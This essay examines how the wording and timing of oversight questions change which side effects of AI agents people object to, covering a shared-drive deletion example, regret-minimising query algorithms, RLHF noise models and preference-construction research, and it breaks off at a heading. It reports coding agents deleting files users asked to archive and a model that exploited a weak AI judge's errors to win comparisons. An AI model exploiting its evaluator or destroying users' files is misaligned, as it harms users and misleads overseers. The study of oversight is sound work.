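# How the wording and timing of a question change which side effects people object to

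## What a side effect is, and how an AI system can ask about it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or steering a robot. A *side effect* is a change that an AI system causes while doing a task and that was not part of what its user asked it to achieve. Most side effects bother nobody. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a housekeeping robot that drains its battery and opens doors as it cleans. The owner expects the battery to drain, but would object to an open door that lets the cat out.

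An *objection* is a person's expressed judgement that a side effect should not happen, or should not have happened. An AI system can learn about objections by asking. An *oversight query* is any question that a person answers so that the answer can guide, permit or correct the system. The answers can depend not only on the side effect but also on the words used to describe it, whether the question comes before or after the event, and what alternatives the person sees.

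Much of the technical literature includes in its definition of a side effect the judgement that the effect is unwanted. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use "negative side effects" to mean undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces side effects to a gap between the outcome and what the designer intended. It is clearer to separate the change from the judgement. The loss of 300 files from a disk is a fact, and the AI system asks about it to find out whether anybody minds.

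Lost files are a common side effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 207 of these, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack, and 39% of those 207 involved deletion. One agent deleted files that its user had told it to archive. People file such reports because something went wrong, so the collection can't show how often agents lose files. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, using a benchmark they built from real code repositories. They gave two open-source agents jobs like removing one stray file from a package or moving a function into another file. Depending on the agent and the model behind it, 8% to 24% of runs ended with the loss of a file that nobody had asked the agent to delete.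 Those models date from 2025, and the figures may not hold for newer ones.

### Why nobody can write the full list in advance

Zhang and colleagues doubt that users can list everything an agent must leave alone. A user "often lacks the time, patience, or foresight" to go through every feature of the surroundings, and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases. Designers are not much better placed to make the list. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2020) give three reasons why an agent may start with no information about its side effects. First, side effects are hard to foresee. Second, the agent may be used somewhere unlike the place where it was tested. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that had not come up before the machines were used in homes in Asia. Third, many side effects are bad only because they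 go against a particular user's preferences.

Longer lists of prohibitions are of limited help. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), hand-written prohibitions are usually incomplete, and more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps. The developers of current systems seem to accept this. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, one reason was that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

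The problem of user preferences differs from the other two because foresight alone would not solve it. In the running example of *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a robot must push a box across a room as fast as possible, and the quickest route crosses a rug and dirties it. A user who dislikes a dirty rug may still accept one if the clean route takes ten times as long. The paper's notation separates the probability of a side effect from its penalty. In this notation, ζ is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through, and E is its environment. The function *N*(ζ, E) gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the side effect occurs. A second function, *R*<sub>N,θ</sub>(ζ, E), gives the penalty it deserves, where θ is the user's tolerance. An engineer could estimate *N* by watching the robot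 and the rug, but only the user can supply θ. The notation does not include the wording of the question, so θ stays the same however somebody asks about the rug.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for the agent. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into *free*, which it knows it may change, *locked*, which it knows it may not, and *unknown*. It treats unknown features as locked until the user permits a change. In their example, the agent has to turn off a switch across the room. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet, and other paths involve moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The user knows what is in the boxes but the agent does not, so the natural way for it to find out is to ask. They say that asking about every feature would be "unbearably tedious". In later work, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same three researchers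 look for an algorithm that asks about as few side effects as possible.

### Four forms of query

An *approval request* asks for a yes or a no before the agent acts. Many coding agents already pause for approval before they run a command. The format is simple, but the answer carries little information. In the 2022 experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which used simulated box-pushing and driving, the agent presented single actions for approval. It recorded a penalty of zero for each approved action and one fixed penalty for each refusal. With a strict judge, who refused any action with a bad side effect, the agent learned the same penalty for mild and severe side effects. With a lenient judge, who refused only actions with severe side effects, it learned no penalty for mild ones. The researchers also point out that people may find it hard to judge an action in isolation, without seeing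 the agent's overall behavior.

*Approval of a whole plan* deals with that last difficulty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 2025, has a worked example in which a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sets out the flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, the transfers, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks once whether to go ahead. The user thereby agrees to a scope that includes acceptable side effects, such as money spent. OpenAI's worry about the alternative is that constant confirmations of trivial actions would train people to approve everything. A single yes to a plan has its own weakness, since it covers side effects that the user may never have pictured. (OpenAI has since replaced this version, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new one similar to the old in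 philosophy and practice.)

In a *comparison of two behaviours*, the person picks between two things the system might do. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) applies this to robots. The user repeatedly chooses between two paths, and the program works out from these choices how much the user cares about different properties of a path. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a way of choosing the pair so that each behaviour would be the best one for some possible user. With comparisons, people don't have to put a number on their dislike, but their choices don't show whether they find either behaviour acceptable, since someone who prefers a dirty carpet to a broken vase may still object to both.

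In an *after-the-fact review*, the reviewer is asked to judge an action once it is over. The reviewer can look at a result instead of imagining one, but only if they notice it. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that show when users became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and the rest did not notice at all. A review may also come too late to undo the harm. Of the reports that show whether recovery was possible, 40% describe losses that nobody could fully reverse.

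Comparisons and ratings also shape AI models before ordinary users encounter them, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate samples of a model's behaviour, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the original model so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model. Judgements about a limited set of samples therefore affect how the model behaves in situations no rater saw. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests using this general kind of human feedback to learn which side effects people do and do not want. If the raters' judgements depended on how the samples presented a deletion, the reward model can learn that dependence too.

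### One deletion, six questions

Suppose that a team asks an AI agent to free space on its shared drive. The drive holds 10,000 files, 300 of which are old drafts, and the agent settles on deleting the drafts. The team wanted space and never asked to lose any drafts, so their loss is a side effect, even though it is also the means by which the agent does the job. (OpenAI likewise lists deleting files on a user's computer among its examples of side effects.) Everyone on the team knows these numbers. They also know that a deleted file is gone for good and that the agent leaves all other files alone. The agent, or whoever supervises it, could put the matter to them in any of these ways:

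| Time of asking | Description | Alternative shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Delete | None | "The agent will delete 300 old drafts. Do you object?" |
| Before | Keep | None | "The agent will keep 97% of the files, everything except the old drafts. Do you object?" |
| After | Delete | None | "The agent has deleted 300 old drafts. Do you object?" |
| After | Keep | None | "The agent has kept 97% of the files, everything except the old drafts. Do you object?" |
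| Before | Delete | Archive | "The agent will delete 300 old drafts. It could move them to a slower archive instead. Do you object to the deletion?" |
| After | Delete | Archive | "The agent has deleted 300 old drafts. It could have moved them to a slower archive instead. Do you object to the deletion?" |

The archive is storage outside the drive, where the drafts would survive but take a few minutes to open. Combining each of the two descriptions with each of the two times and each of the two sets of alternatives would give eight questions. The two missing questions combine "keep 97%" with the archive, and a researcher would need them to find out whether the archive matters more under one description than the other.

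Only the change of description leaves the facts the same. Deleting 300 files out of 10,000 is the same event as keeping 97% of them, so "delete 300 old drafts" and "keep 97% of the files" are two *frames*, or ways to describe the same facts in a question. If more people object under one frame than under the other, when asked at the same time and with the same alternatives, the difference is a *framing effect*. But the two frames are equivalent only because of what the team already knows. A stranger who read "delete 300 drafts" could not tell whether the drive held 400 files or a million, and one who read only "keep 97% of the files" might reasonably fear that the other 3% included a signed contract. Strangers who answered the two questions differently would be responding to different information.

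An objection can save the drafts only if the agent asks before deleting them. After that, it can at most affect what the agent does next time. The timing may also change the *baseline*, the state of affairs with which a person compares the change. Before the deletion, the obvious baseline is the drive with all its files. Afterwards, one colleague may compare today's drive with last week's, another may take the emptier drive as normal, and a third may think of the drive as it would have been had the agent done nothing, perhaps too full for anyone to save their work. Engineers also have to choose a baseline when they program a penalty for side effects. One method that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested in 2022 compared each action with taking no action, which they call the inaction baseline.

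Mentioning the archive adds a fact and enlarges the *choice set*, the options a person sees when judging or choosing. Someone who hears only about the deletion may think it is the only way to free space, and compare losing 300 drafts with having a full drive. Once they know about the archive, they can compare that loss with a few minutes' wait. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

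There are three views of why people's answers change with the wording or timing of a question. The first is that each member of the team already has a settled objection to losing the drafts, or has none, and a question whose wording or timing changes the answer fails to measure this accurately. The second is that people form the objection as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. The third is that the versions of the question differ in substance, so a person can object in one, accept in another, and be right both times.

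## The view that people have settled objections which a good question measures

Suppose someone on the team accepts "The agent will keep 97% of the files, everything except the old drafts." A week later she needs one of the drafts, and says she would never have agreed if she had thought about what the sentence meant. The natural reading is that she objected to losing the drafts all along but did not report that objection when she said yes. If she had no objection until she went looking for the draft, it is hard to say what she got wrong when she answered.

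The first view is persuasive in large part because this complaint is so ordinary. On this view, an objection is like a person's weight. If two scales disagree about the same person, at least one of them is wrong, but the person still has a weight.

### Bias and random error

Survey researchers can write the view as an equation:

answer = true objection + bias of the frame + random error

Person *i* answering under frame *f* gives *y*<sub>if</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>f</sub> + *e*<sub>if</sub>, where *t* is the person's settled objection. The random error *e* covers misread words, slips of the finger and passing moods, and it averages to zero. The bias *b* pushes answers in the same direction every time somebody uses that frame.

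In a made-up example, people rate their objection to losing the drafts from 0 (don't mind) to 10 (object strongly), and the true average is 5. The "delete" frame adds 1 point and the "keep 97%" frame subtracts half a point. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, partly because people differ and partly because of random error. Under the "delete" frame, the average of 25 answers will typically be within about 0.5 of 6, and the average of 2,500 answers within about 0.05. Collecting more answers doesn't bring the average closer to 5, and the narrow margin of error makes the wrong number look trustworthy. An AI agent with a single user is worse off because it usually has only one answer and can't average anything.

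A split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings of one question, can detect the problem. Suppose 500 people answer under each frame, and the average is 6.0 under the delete frame and 4.5 under the keep frame. Because the halves are random, their true objections should be about equal and cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. The difference of 1.5 points therefore estimates *b*<sub>delete</sub> − *b*<sub>keep</sub>, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.8.

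The same cancellation means that the experiment can't identify the true average. A gap of 1.5 fits a true average of 5 with biases of +1 and −0.5, but it also fits a true average of 6 with an unbiased "delete" frame and a "keep" frame that lowers the result by 1.5. Averaging the two results gives 5.25, which would be right only if the two biases were equal and opposite. Researchers sometimes have a reason to expect that. For example, when people compare two video clips side by side, a habit of picking the left one helps each clip equally often if the researcher keeps swapping sides. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that "delete" raises the measured objection by exactly as much as "keep" lowers it.

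A researcher can find the bias of a single question only when the true answer is known from another source, and economists can create such cases. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) ran a simple experiment in which they already knew what the participants preferred, but their measurement failed to recover those preferences. They attributed the gap to some participants misunderstanding how their choices led to payoffs. The dispute that followed concerned a procedure in which a seller names the lowest price they would accept and a random draw then sets an offer. If the offer is high enough, the sale goes through at the offered price. A seller does best by naming what the object is truly worth to them, but one who mistakes the procedure for haggling will name a higher price.

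This is about the best possible evidence for the measurement view, because the experimenters knew *t* and could see that the answers differed from it. It shows that a question can change people's answers without changing their preference, but not that this is what usually happens when answers change.

### Discovered preferences

The best-known version of this view in economics is the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which Charles Plott set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences but doesn't necessarily act on them at first. Biases can influence what people do in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their underlying preferences. Even the psychologists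 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose 1979 paper on prospect theory helped establish that real choices break the rules of rational choice, wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. They offered no evidence for this, and Sugden suspects that the concession was tactical.

If frames bias people because the task is new to them, as the hypothesis holds, the gap between frames should shrink with practice. The bare survey equation does not make this prediction.

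The best-known support for this view comes from a different gap, the *endowment effect*, which is the tendency to value a thing more highly because one owns it. Researchers can test for it by giving people one of two goods at random and letting them swap. If ownership makes no difference and swapping takes no effort, about half should swap, so a lower share suggests an endowment effect. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied two real marketplaces where people traded things like sports cards and collectors' pins. The more market experience people had, the closer their behaviour came to what standard economic theory predicts. This could be because people without an endowment effect are more likely to take up trading, so List also ran an experiment to separate the two explanations, and found that experience itself played a significant part.

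Traders get feedback that users of AI agents mostly lack. A dealer who overvalues a card finds out when nobody buys it, but someone who approves a deletion may not learn for months, if ever, that a draft mattered, and may have approved hundreds of other things in between. So List's result shows that experience can remove a bias under good conditions, but it would be a stretch to infer that people who approve many commands get better at approving them.

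Experience also doesn't remove every inconsistency. In a later experiment with repeated markets, Sugden and his co-authors found that the gap between buying and selling prices faded, as Plott would expect, but that *preference reversals* did not, where someone chooses option A over option B yet puts a higher price on B. Preference reversals are the more worrying of the two for oversight queries, since the options stay the same and only the form of the question changes. Misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation either. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested Cason and Plott's suggestion by checking which participants understood the pricing procedure, and found a robust endowment effect even among those who did.

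In a 1996 comment on Plott, which Sugden quotes, Kahneman objected that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when their behaviour was not, and used psychology only to explain the errors. He compared this with eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because the visual system uses blur as a sign of distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Someone who studied only the mistakes would not learn how vision works. Similarly, if the word "delete" alarms people more than it should on one occasion, the alarm may come from the same process that lets them notice real losses on others. The survey equation has separate terms for the objection and the bias, but a single process may produce both.

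Kahneman nevertheless kept part of the measurement view, perhaps the most useful part. In a 2015 email exchange with Sugden, he recalled asking people two versions of a question. In one, you arrive at the theatre, find that you have lost your ticket, and decide whether to buy another. In the other, you find that you have lost the same amount in cash and decide whether to buy a ticket. People who met the lost ticket first and refused to buy often switched to buying when they reached the lost cash. Those who met the lost cash first stayed with buying when they reached the lost ticket. Kahneman inferred that people themselves regarded the cash version as the better guide to what they wanted. If he was right, the respondents had judged which frame had distorted their choice, and a split-ballot experiment can't provide that judgement.

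The observation was informal. In a related case, Kahneman and Tversky showed people their conflicting answers to a problem about a deadly disease, which described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost. People were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either answer was the true one. Sugden doubts that the theatre case is typical. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, written with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argues that it is a mistake to attribute context-dependent choices to errors of reasoning. Those who think that people construct their preferences while answering would say that the dumbfounded respondents had no settled answer to find.

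### How an agent chooses what to ask

Engineers who work on side effects have mostly adopted the measurement view without arguing for it. The clearest case is the 2018 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, which classes features as free, locked or unknown. The agent already has one safe way to do its task and is looking for a better one. It may ask the user once about at most *k* features.

The algorithm first works out which features are worth asking about. In the example with the switch, the robot finds the best route under different sets of permissions. If the user permitted everything, it would cross the carpet. If the user ruled out the carpet, it would move the first box and open an inner door. If the first box were also ruled out, it would move the second, and if it could move neither, it would walk around the boxes and open the door. The carpet, the two boxes and the inner door therefore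 matter. The best route never involves a third box or another door, whatever the user permits, so the robot has no reason to mention them. The four features that matter can be locked in 16 combinations, and the algorithm can skip 11 of these because an earlier calculation already covers them.

Next, it compares the possible queries. Let *Q* be the features it asks about and *C* the features that the user really is willing to see changed. After the reply, the agent may change only what is in both sets, and *u*(*Q*, *C*) is the value of the best plan it can then follow. If a different query *Q*′ would have led to a better plan, the shortfall is the agent's regret. The agent can't know *C* in advance, so it looks at the worst case for each query and picks the query whose worst case is mildest:

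*Q*\* = arg min<sub>Q</sub> max<sub>Q′, C</sub> [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)]

Zhang and colleagues give no travel times for this example, so the ones here are invented. The user has already said that the robot may open the inner door, so the long route around the boxes is safe, and it takes 14 seconds. Crossing the carpet would take 6 seconds, moving the first box 9, and moving the second box 10. The robot may ask the user about one feature.

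| Robot asks about | Worst case | Robot's time | Time after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Carpet refused, first box allowed | 14 s | 9 s | 5 s |
| First box | First box refused, carpet allowed | 14 s | 6 s | 8 s |
| Second box | Second box refused, carpet allowed | 14 s | 6 s | 8 s |

So it asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and the first box, because that pair has the lowest maximum regret, 4 seconds. The maximum regret is 5 seconds for the carpet and the second box, and 8 seconds for the two boxes.

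The choice isn't always this obvious, because it can help to ask about a fallback route. In a case with three carpets from the researchers' slides, regret can reach 10 with a greedy method but only 1 with the best pair of questions. In a similar case in the paper, the greedy method asks about both carpets on the ideal route, while the best query replaces one of them with a carpet on another route.

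The 2018 algorithm doesn't help an agent that has no safe plan. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues let the agent ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The agent starts with a probability that the user will permit each change, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

In one of their examples, retold here with a door and two carpets, two routes go through the same door and then cross different carpets. The user permits the door with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6. An agent that pursues the likeliest route asks about a carpet first, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door is better. Half the time the user refuses, which rules out both routes after one question. Otherwise the agent asks about a carpet, and needs a third question only if the user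 refuses that one. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

To find such questions in larger problems, the agent tracks how close it is to having a permitted route and how close it is to having every route blocked. It then picks the question it expects to make the most progress on both. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, this method needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds of computing per question in the largest rooms.

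Both algorithms treat the user's answer as independent of how the agent asks. In the mathematics, the user has already settled whether each feature is free or locked, and the reply reveals which. The 2020 paper assumes that the human understands the robot's way of describing features. In the slides, the robot asks, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", and the calculation would be the same if it asked permission to "leave everything except the boxes where it is". The 2018 paper discusses finer questions, such as whether a door may stay open or must be closed again afterwards, but these concern different events, not different ways of describing the same event.

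It was reasonable to hold the wording fixed to study what to ask about, but it left the algorithms unable to detect framing effects. Survey researchers detect these by asking the same thing in two ways, which the algorithms can't do because they save the user's time by never asking about the same feature twice. If the team member's yes to "keep 97%" was a mistake, the agent classifies the drafts as "free" and has no reason to ask about them again. The drafts are lost even though the agent kept its promise to change only what the user has permitted.

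Later work also lets the agent choose the form of the question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that groups similar situations and asks most often about the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It can request a plain approval, an approval with the severity of the side effect attached, a correction, a choice between two actions or a demonstration, or it can track where the person looks. It chooses a format based on how much it has learned from each one, how much effort each requires from the person and how likely the person is to reply. Across four simulated tasks, choosing formats this way led to side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. The robot learned quickly from corrections but needed constant supervision, while learning from approvals required many more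 answers.

Some question formats convey more than others. When two actions are both unsafe, for instance, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot records it as acceptable, which is a measurement error. The person's own view never changes, because the researchers assume that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". They leave it to future user studies to check this assumption.

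### Noisy people, and people who lean

Defenders of the measurement view can accept that people sometimes answer wrongly, because most methods that learn from comparisons already allow for mistakes. Suppose a user really prefers archiving the drafts to deleting them, by an amount *d*. A common model puts the probability of choosing the archive at 1/(1 + e<sup>−β*d*</sup>), where β is the user's reliability. With *d* = 1, a careful user with β = 3 picks the archive 95% of the time, and a careless one with β = 0.1 picks it 52% of the time. The model accounts for raters who contradict themselves by assigning them a low β, and the system then gives their answers less weight or asks more questions.

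Engineers have built methods on this idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that give every annotator a separate β and send questions to the people whose expertise should help most. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) considers how reliable each answer is likely to be, so it looks for pairs of options that are similar enough to be informative but different enough for people to tell apart. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the best selection method needed 413 comparisons to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%, while random questions needed 958. Noisier answers raised both counts but increased the relative advantage of good selection. People may welcome better-chosen questions too. The 25 participants in the user study of *CRED* (2026)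 found its comparisons easier to judge and less mentally demanding.

All this works as long as the mistakes are random. Under the formula, a user who prefers the archive chooses it at least half the time, however low β falls. If some way of describing the options leads 60% of such users to choose deletion, the model can fit their answers with a positive β only by making *d* negative, which would mean that they prefer deletion. Collecting more answers would only strengthen the apparent evidence for that false preference. Picking out the most reliable annotators may not help, because someone whom the frame sways every time is perfectly consistent. Engineers could add a separate term for the frame, but that brings back the survey equation, and answers under two frames would again reveal only the difference between two biases.

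*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can happen when a system learns from a biased judge. The team trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons judged by AI instead of people. Their main finding was that one common way of selecting informative comparisons did little or no better than picking at random, while each round took about 20 times as long. They also found that a model trained to please a weak judge could win more than 90% of that judge's comparisons against its earlier self while its accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10%. They interpreted such results as a sign that the model had exploited the judge's errors or broken down.

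The most promising recent attempt to deal with errors that lean concerns attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the single β with one for each feature of a choice, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends on

Σ<sub>l</sub> β<sub>l</sub> *w*<sub>l</sub> [φ<sub>l</sub>(A) − φ<sub>l</sub>(B)]

Here φ<sub>l</sub> is how much of feature *l* an option has, *w*<sub>l</sub> is how much the person cares about it, and β<sub>l</sub> is how much they attended to it. If a question makes people think only about the few minutes' wait for an archived file, they will repeatedly choose deletion. A system with this information could set β for the drafts to zero. It would then learn nothing about the drafts from those answers, which is better than learning something false.

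The robot needs information about which features the person was paying attention to, though. The researchers' robot tries to direct that attention by naming the features it is uncertain about and asking the person to focus on them. They tested this with 12 people, who compared ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. Better-chosen questions and the request to focus each brought the robot significantly closer to the right goals, and combining them helped more. Some participants found the request useful. One preferred to balance the features without it, and another was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. Simulations supported that concern. When only one feature needed attention, the benefit of the request peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how that feature traded off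 against the rest.

The researchers in this study could tell that the cue made answers more accurate because they had told the participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. As in Cason and Plott's experiment, the right answer was known beforehand. But nobody has told the team how much to care about 300 old drafts. An agent that asked them to "please focus on the drafts" would probably hear more objections, with no right answer to check them against.

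## The view that people form their objections while answering

The members of the team may not have decided how much they care about the old drafts before they are asked. Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering *constructed preferences*. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic repeats a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire says that he calls pitches as he sees them, which fits the measurement view that the pitch is a fact he may misjudge. Another says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thought that many preferences are like the second umpire's pitches, in that they don't exist until someone has to state them.

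On this view, a team member who rejects "delete 300 old drafts" but accepts the same cleanup worded as "keep 97% of the files" hasn't misreported anything. She already disliked losing work and having a full drive, but she hadn't weighed one against the other for these drafts until the agent asked, and the wording of the question affected how she weighed them.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

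Some answers reflect even less prior opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Gradual changes of mind didn't explain this inconsistency. If opinions had drifted, people's answers in the second interview would have predicted their answers in the third better than those in the first did, but both predicted them equally well.

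Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Under that model, if 13 in 20 people repeated their answer, about 30% had a real opinion, because those people would always repeat themselves and half of the other 70% would do so by chance. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for the others.

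A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion. For example, a coding agent might ask whether it may regenerate the lock file, which records the exact versions of the software a project depends on, and a user who has never heard of a lock file might click "yes". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ratings used in RLHF also contain non-attitudes and constructed preferences.

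Later researchers replied that people do have stable opinions and that vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found both views unsatisfactory. They pointed out that "measurement error" typically made up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody had explained what the error consisted of. Non-attitudes, where people without a real opinion answer at random, can explain why answers vary, but not why including the word "delete" in a question shifts them in a particular direction.

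### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Gambling experiments provided some of the first clear evidence of such shifts. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

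The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) showed a preference reversal in every pair where they had chosen it, by asking a higher price for the long shot.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Under the best-fitting model of pure carelessness, reversals in the two directions should be equally common, but students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. They also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preference for the safer bet as just as strong when they went on to reverse it as when they didn't.

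Eleven of 14 students reversed at least some of their choices in a version with real money and a roulette wheel, although Lichtenstein and Slovic asked everything three times and reminded them of their earlier answers. One man chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would not have exposed the contradiction between his choices and his prices.

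The researchers then pressed 11 students to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, which fits the measurement view if they had noticed a mistake. Three gave way only after seeing how somebody could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two wouldn't change anything. One student said the long shot's worth to him had changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

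The economists Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and David Grether ran experiments on preference reversals in 1979 that were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they offered special incentives, controlled for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved strangely around psychologists. The reversals still occurred, though other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

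The best explanation seems to be that each way of asking makes some facts easier to use. A seller has to name a sum of money, so he starts from the sum he could win and lowers it, usually by too little. Slovic and his colleagues tested this by replacing some cash prizes with ones that are harder to price, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema. The reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

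The form of the question also matters when lives are at stake. In an experiment on road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same information with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The researchers think people choosing between programmes look for a reason they can defend, while people filling in a number have to work out a trade-off.

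An agent could likewise ask the team to choose between deleting and archiving the drafts, or ask how long a wait for an archived file would be as bad as losing the drafts. If the road safety result carries over, the team's answers would protect more drafts when it is asked to choose than when it is asked for a waiting time.

### Sampling reasons from memory

Zaller and Feldman propose a mechanism to explain both why people's answers vary when a question is repeated and why they shift with its wording and timing. They say most people hold conflicting *considerations*, or reasons to favour one side, on most issues. A question brings a few of these to mind, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up. People then answer by averaging the considerations they have in mind.

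Suppose a team member has ten considerations about the drafts. Four count against deletion (somebody may need an old paragraph, and nobody can get it back) and six count in favour (the drive is full, and the final versions are safe). All ten carry equal weight. If only one comes to mind, the probability that she objects is

P(object) = *wa* / (*wa* + *b*)

There are *a* = 4 considerations against deletion and *b* = 6 in favour. The wording determines *w*, how many times more likely each consideration against is to come to mind than each one in favour. The values of *w* below are invented. In the last column, she thinks of three considerations, possibly the same one more than once, and goes with the majority.

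| Wording | *w* | Objects, if one comes to mind | Objects, if three come to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly neutral | 1 | 40% | 35% |
| "Delete 300 old drafts" | 3 | 67% | 74% |
| "Keep 97% of the files" | 1/3 | 18% | 9% |

The only thing about her that changes from row to row is which considerations she can easily recall. Thinking harder doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of the wording. When she recalls three considerations instead of one, the gap between the two frames grows from 49 to 65 percentage points, because the wording influences each one she recalls. The wording would stop mattering only if she recalled all ten, and she would then accept the deletion by six to four. A colleague whose considerations all count against deletion would object under any wording.

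Zaller and Feldman's interviewers asked people what was going through their minds, which provided unusually direct evidence. In 1987, several hundred Americans answered questions about government services, job guarantees and aid to black Americans, most of them twice, a month apart. Among those who talked through each issue before answering, about 75% showed some sign of conflict. In May, one teacher insisted on more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher didn't mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big.

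The teacher didn't sound torn in either interview, and this was typical. Conflict within one interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would change, but conflict between the two interviews was a much better predictor. In the half of the sample who explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks were evenly split did so only 50% to 59% of the time, though there were just 7 to 11 of them on each issue. If users of AI agents are like the teacher, asking them "Are you sure?" won't reveal much about whether their answers will change.

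A sceptic could say that people answer first and find reasons later. There is a hint of this in the data, since remarks made after an answer had a correlation with it of about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for remarks made before it. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors, and admit that correlations alone can't prove that the considerations caused the answers.

They predicted that people who talked through an issue first would give more stable answers, because they would draw on more considerations, but this didn't happen. If anything, less informed people's answers became less stable, although a difference in how the two groups could decline to answer makes the comparison harder to interpret. Other psychologists had found that explaining an attitude brings up reasons that are easy to put into words and crowds out feelings. So an approval form with a box for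 "reasons" may not collect better answers than one that asks only for a yes or no.

### Which reasons come first

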